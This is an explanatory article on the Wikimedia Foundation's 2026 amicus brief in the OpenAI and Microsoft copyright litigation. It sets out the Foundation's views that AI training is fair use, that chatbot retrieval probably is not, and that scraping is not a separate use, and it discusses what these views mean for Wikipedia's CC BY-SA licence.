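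Paid access is also voluntary, so companies can keep scraping a website unless it manages to block them. InternetLab, a Brazilian think tank, called for arrangements that require AI companies to pay but keep access free for the public, in a report that the Wikimedia Foundation supported and publicised in early 2026. For Wikipedia, the charge would have to be for the use of its servers, since the text itself is free.

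## The 2026 court brief on AI training and chatbot answers

Wikipedia's text is free but comes with conditions, and copyright law determines whether AI companies have to meet them. On 29 October 2026, the Foundation asked a federal court in New York for permission to file an amicus brief on that question in the litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, reports that the Foundation made three claims: training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use; fetching web pages and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers probably was not; and scraping a page did not by itself amount to a "use" under copyright law.

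### The case and the filing

The litigation began with separate lawsuits, including one by the Authors Guild in September 2023 and one by The New York Times that December. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked him for summary judgment, a ruling on fair use and related claims without a trial. The news plaintiffs, the Times and four other publishers, say the companies copied more than 10.8 million of their articles.

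The Foundation's outside lawyer, Rhett Millsaps, signed the brief with three in-house lawyers, including Stephen LaPorte and Jacob Rogers, who had handled the letters from Washington the year before. In its motion, the Foundation told Stein that it could explain how a ruling would affect projects built on Creative Commons licences, and that building machine-learning tools had given it a more balanced view than either side's. It also said neither side had explored in depth how retrieval disturbs the flow of information between authors and their audiences. Rijo questions this last point, with some reason, since OpenAI devotes about nine of the 26 pages in its own motion to retrieval.

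Albanese counted 52 briefs by the 30 October deadline, of which 26 supported the plaintiffs, 18 the defendants and eight neither (*Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus Briefs*, 2026). Hendrix reported that Judge Stein approved the filing of 56 briefs on 6 November, including the Foundation's (*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). As of 11 November, he had not ruled on fair use.

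The Wikimedia Foundation supported neither party. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association and Public Knowledge, which often agree with it about copyright, backed OpenAI and Microsoft.

### How fair use affects the licence

CC BY-SA requires credit and the same terms for adaptations, but its text excludes uses that an exception such as fair use already covers. If Stein finds that a particular use is fair, the licence does not require an AI company to credit Wikipedia's volunteers for it. If he finds that it isn't, the company infringes the volunteers' copyright unless it meets the licence's conditions.

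The same ruling would affect The Times differently, because the newspaper has not given the public permission to copy its articles. A company that needed permission would have to negotiate a price or stop using them. Wikipedia's volunteers have already agreed to let anyone copy their work, provided that reusers credit them and share any adaptations under the same licence.

Judges weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: its purpose, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the original's market. They are more likely to excuse a "transformative" use, which serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Because judges can assess each use separately, they could approve training and reject retrieval, as the Foundation wants.

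### Training

The Foundation agrees with OpenAI and Microsoft about training. In its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI argues that newspapers write articles to engage readers, whereas it used them to extract patterns of language and facts about the world. It considers copying whole articles reasonable because it designed its models not to display them. OpenAI also says that the Times loses nothing that copyright protects when someone learns a fact from ChatGPT instead of the newspaper, because nobody owns facts.

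OpenAI relies on two 2025 California rulings, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, which both favoured the developers on training. The Times replies that training is not transformative and that the California authors had not shown that AI outputs competed with their books, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The Meta ruling is also a weak precedent for OpenAI. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the judge described the evidence before him as thin, and the publishers quote his suggestion that news may be more vulnerable than other writing to indirect competition from AI.

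The two sides also disagree about whether the publishers have lost anything. An economist hired by OpenAI found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the plaintiffs' websites any less. The publishers cite Microsoft's records, which show that people click through to the publishers' sites less often from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search, though the figures are redacted in the public version of their brief. OpenAI also points to record subscriptions at the Times, but this is weak evidence because the newspaper might have grown faster without ChatGPT. It also reveals little about Wikipedia, which does not sell subscriptions.

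In its announcement, quoted in The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit*, the Foundation argued that courts could hold back technology if they read fair use too narrowly. They could also limit the tools available to projects like Wikipedia, whose editors already use AI to detect vandalism and plagiarism. The administration agrees that training is fair use, and the Justice Department filed a statement in early September urging Stein to rule that way. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, reads this as a request that courts separate internal training from what a chatbot shows the public. The Foundation makes a similar distinction, but also wants the judge to rule against the companies on retrieval.

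### Retrieval

OpenAI calls its retrieval system Browse. When a user asks about today's news, ChatGPT turns the question into a search query and sends it to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which returns links and short snippets. ChatGPT then chooses which pages to request, takes relevant excerpts from them and writes an answer that links to its sources. OpenAI argues that this is fair use because the system copies pages only to extract facts, does not show users the excerpts, and limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer. It adds that in more than 96% of the alleged infringements, it received only a snippet from Bing and never requested the page.

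The publishers disagree about both the law and what users see. In the *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026), newspapers allege that Copilot reproduced an entire article word for word one day after it was published online. The article was almost certainly too new to be in the model's training data, so the system must have fetched it. The newspapers also allege that the answer had no prominent link to the article's publisher, the Chicago Tribune. If the allegations are accurate, readers had no need to visit the newspaper's website and little help finding it.

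The Foundation sides with the publishers and has its own interest in their success, because Wikipedia's articles rely on published sources. It warned in its announcement that "blanket fair use" could lead to a more closed web with fewer secondary sources. A newspaper that loses readers to chatbots may put more of its work behind a paywall or produce less, leaving Wikipedia's volunteers with less to cite.

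It is less clear how much retrieval the Foundation would restrict. Rijo describes it as objecting to chatbots that fetch pages and reproduce them. C-Level's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026), from a Brazilian business site, likewise says permission should be necessary when a chatbot reproduces protected material in an answer. The A.V. Club describes a broader objection to using copyrighted material in retrieval at all. The difference matters because many chatbot answers only paraphrase. If OpenAI's description of Browse is accurate, it could continue much as it does now under the narrower reading, but under the broader one it would need permission to put an excerpt into the model's input even if no user saw it.

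OpenAI's second defence is that websites had implicitly agreed to the copying. A site can use a file called robots.txt to tell bots which pages they may visit. OpenAI announced its browsing bot in March 2023 and explained how to block it, but the Times waited nearly a year before blocking it. OpenAI argues that it could reasonably take that delay as consent. The publishers say there was no implied licence, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

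The argument would be harder to make about Wikipedia. The Foundation controls the robots.txt file, but the volunteers own the copyright, so the Foundation probably could not give away their right to credit by failing to block a bot. The volunteers' terms also appear at the bottom of every article, so it is difficult to infer that they silently agreed to different ones.

### Scraping

The Foundation's view of scraping again favours the AI companies. The publishers want Stein to find OpenAI and Microsoft liable at several separate stages, starting with acquiring the articles. If he agreed, OpenAI could win on training and still owe damages for collecting the text. The Foundation's argument would remove that separate liability for pages copied from websites.

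Matthew Sag, a law professor who also supported neither party, takes a similar but more limited position. In his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he argues that acquiring training material from unsavoury sources is "not a distinct use" and that a judge should consider the source when assessing market harm. Going by Rijo's description, the Foundation goes further and would not treat copying a web page as needing a fair use defence.

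This is probably the hardest of the three claims to win. Copyright law gives authors control over reproduction, and a scraper reproduces every page it saves. The California judges also disagreed about whether to judge the acquisition of works separately from training on them. The judge in the Anthropic case found that training was fair use but that the company's permanent library of pirated books was a separate use that was not fair. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. The judge in the Meta case considered the downloading together with the training it was for. Neither case was about public web pages, which a company can collect without using a pirate site.

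The Foundation defended scraping in court even though it had spent much of 2026 telling policymakers what scraping costs it. Its complaint was about overloaded servers, which copyright law does not address. Anyone may already copy Wikipedia under CC BY-SA, so a ruling against scraping would give the Foundation little protection. Such a ruling could also cause trouble for researchers and the Internet Archive.

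### One passage in training and in an answer

Suppose a volunteer adds two sentences to the Wikipedia article on a lighthouse, describing how a storm in 1911 put out its lamp.

An AI developer scrapes a Wikipedia article and, in the Foundation's view, owes nothing for that copy. The developer then extracts the readable text, discards the surrounding code and trains a model on that text. If training is fair use, the CC BY-SA licence does not apply, so the developer does not have to credit Wikipedia or release the model under that licence. This holds whether or not the model is an "adaptation" of the text, which is open to argument.

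A separate federal law forbids intentionally removing copyright information, such as an author's name, with reason to know that this will help infringement. The news plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of doing this when it prepared articles for training. OpenAI replies that if training is fair use, there was no infringement for the removal to help. If Stein agrees, Wikipedia's volunteers would also find it hard to use that law to demand credit when their work is used for training.

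Later, somebody asks the chatbot why the lighthouse went dark in 1911. It searches the web, fetches the article and repeats the volunteer's two sentences. In the Foundation's view, this is probably not fair use, so the licence applies. The company has to identify the licence and credit the source. A link to the article is normally enough credit, because its history page lists the contributors. If the chatbot translates the sentences, the company must release the translation on the same terms, so the user can copy and share it too.

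If the chatbot instead says in different words that a storm put out the lamp, it repeats only a fact. The volunteer has no copyright in that fact, so the company owes no credit for the answer. The company would owe something only if copying the article into the model's input also required permission, and descriptions of the Foundation's position differ on whether it does.

OpenAI says that Browse already links to its sources, so a ruling for the Foundation might change ChatGPT's answers less than expected. The company would mainly have to add a licence notice when it reproduced a passage and share any adaptation on the same terms.

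### When a trained model repeats text

A model can sometimes reproduce the lighthouse passage from its weights, without a search, and the user sees the same two sentences. It would be strange if the company had to credit the volunteer only when the words came from a search.

OpenAI answers that this almost never happens. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the news plaintiffs' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim repetition. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 cases. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts to try to force the models to repeat articles. According to OpenAI, they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those works' text.

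The publishers dispute the evidence from the conversations. In its *Motion for Sanctions* (2026), the Times accuses OpenAI of failing to preserve records that would have shown "substantial and systematic" reliance on and repetition of its work. The publishers are waiting for a decision on that motion before seeking judgment against OpenAI on retrieval and outputs. For now, they are pursuing those claims only against Microsoft.

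The count may also be a poor guide to Wikipedia. The experts searched for news articles, many of them decades old, and popular Wikipedia passages could easily turn up more often. Researchers have found that models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and other websites copy Wikipedia's articles extensively.

Courts could avoid this problem by judging a chatbot's outputs separately from its training. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, argues that courts must assess public outputs use by use and that repeated passages may infringe even if training is fair. OpenAI accepts part of this, stating in a footnote that any claim about a particular output would need its own analysis. A judge could therefore approve training and still require permission whenever a chatbot reproduces protected text, regardless of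 where the system got it. This would be more consistent than a rule that depends on whether the system searched the web.

It would also be harder to comply with, because a model usually has no record of where a memorised passage came from. The developer would have to check answers against a very large collection of text, or train the model not to repeat long passages.

### What companies give back

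Some people in the open-knowledge movement doubt that credit is enough. Open Future, a European think tank that works on the digital commons, argues that openness alone lets powerful companies extract value from shared knowledge without giving any back. In *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) write that Wikipedia's relationship with search engines began as a "symbiosis", grew increasingly asymmetric and then broke down. Alek Tarkowski works for Open Future and Ilario Valdelli for the Swiss Wikimedia chapter, so some of the criticism comes from inside the Wikimedia movement.

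Google's search engine used Wikipedia's articles to improve its results and sent readers in return. They are worried because chatbots send far fewer readers. An open licence gives a schoolteacher and Google the same rights to the text, but Google can make far more money from it.

In *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026), the copyright blog Copyhype uses Wikipedia to make a related case against fair use. It argues that courts should count what society loses when AI weakens the sources it depends on, as well as what society gains. The Foundation shares this concern but opposes denying fair use for AI training.

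The Foundation's position partly answers Open Future. When a chatbot reproduces Wikipedia, the company would have to give credit and keep the text free for others, and a link would at least lead readers back to the article. But the company would owe nothing for training, where it may get much of the value, or for facts it puts into its own words. A link also wouldn't restore Wikipedia's audience if most people were satisfied with the answer and didn't click. Any payment would still be voluntary, through donations or Wikimedia Enterprise.

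The Foundation's position also suits its business of selling data access. If training is fair use, developers can go on building models from Wikipedia, and some will pay for a more convenient copy. If retrieval needs permission, a chatbot company would have to negotiate with newspapers before reproducing their articles, but could reproduce Wikipedia by giving credit and using the same licence. That would give it a reason to use Wikipedia more, and perhaps to buy one of Enterprise's frequently updated feeds. Microsoft is both a defendant and an Enterprise customer, although the Foundation told the court that nobody else had paid for the brief.

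The Foundation argued that scraping is not itself infringement, which works against that commercial interest, because a ruling that it was could push companies towards licensed feeds like Enterprise. This suggests that the Foundation was not simply trying to win customers.
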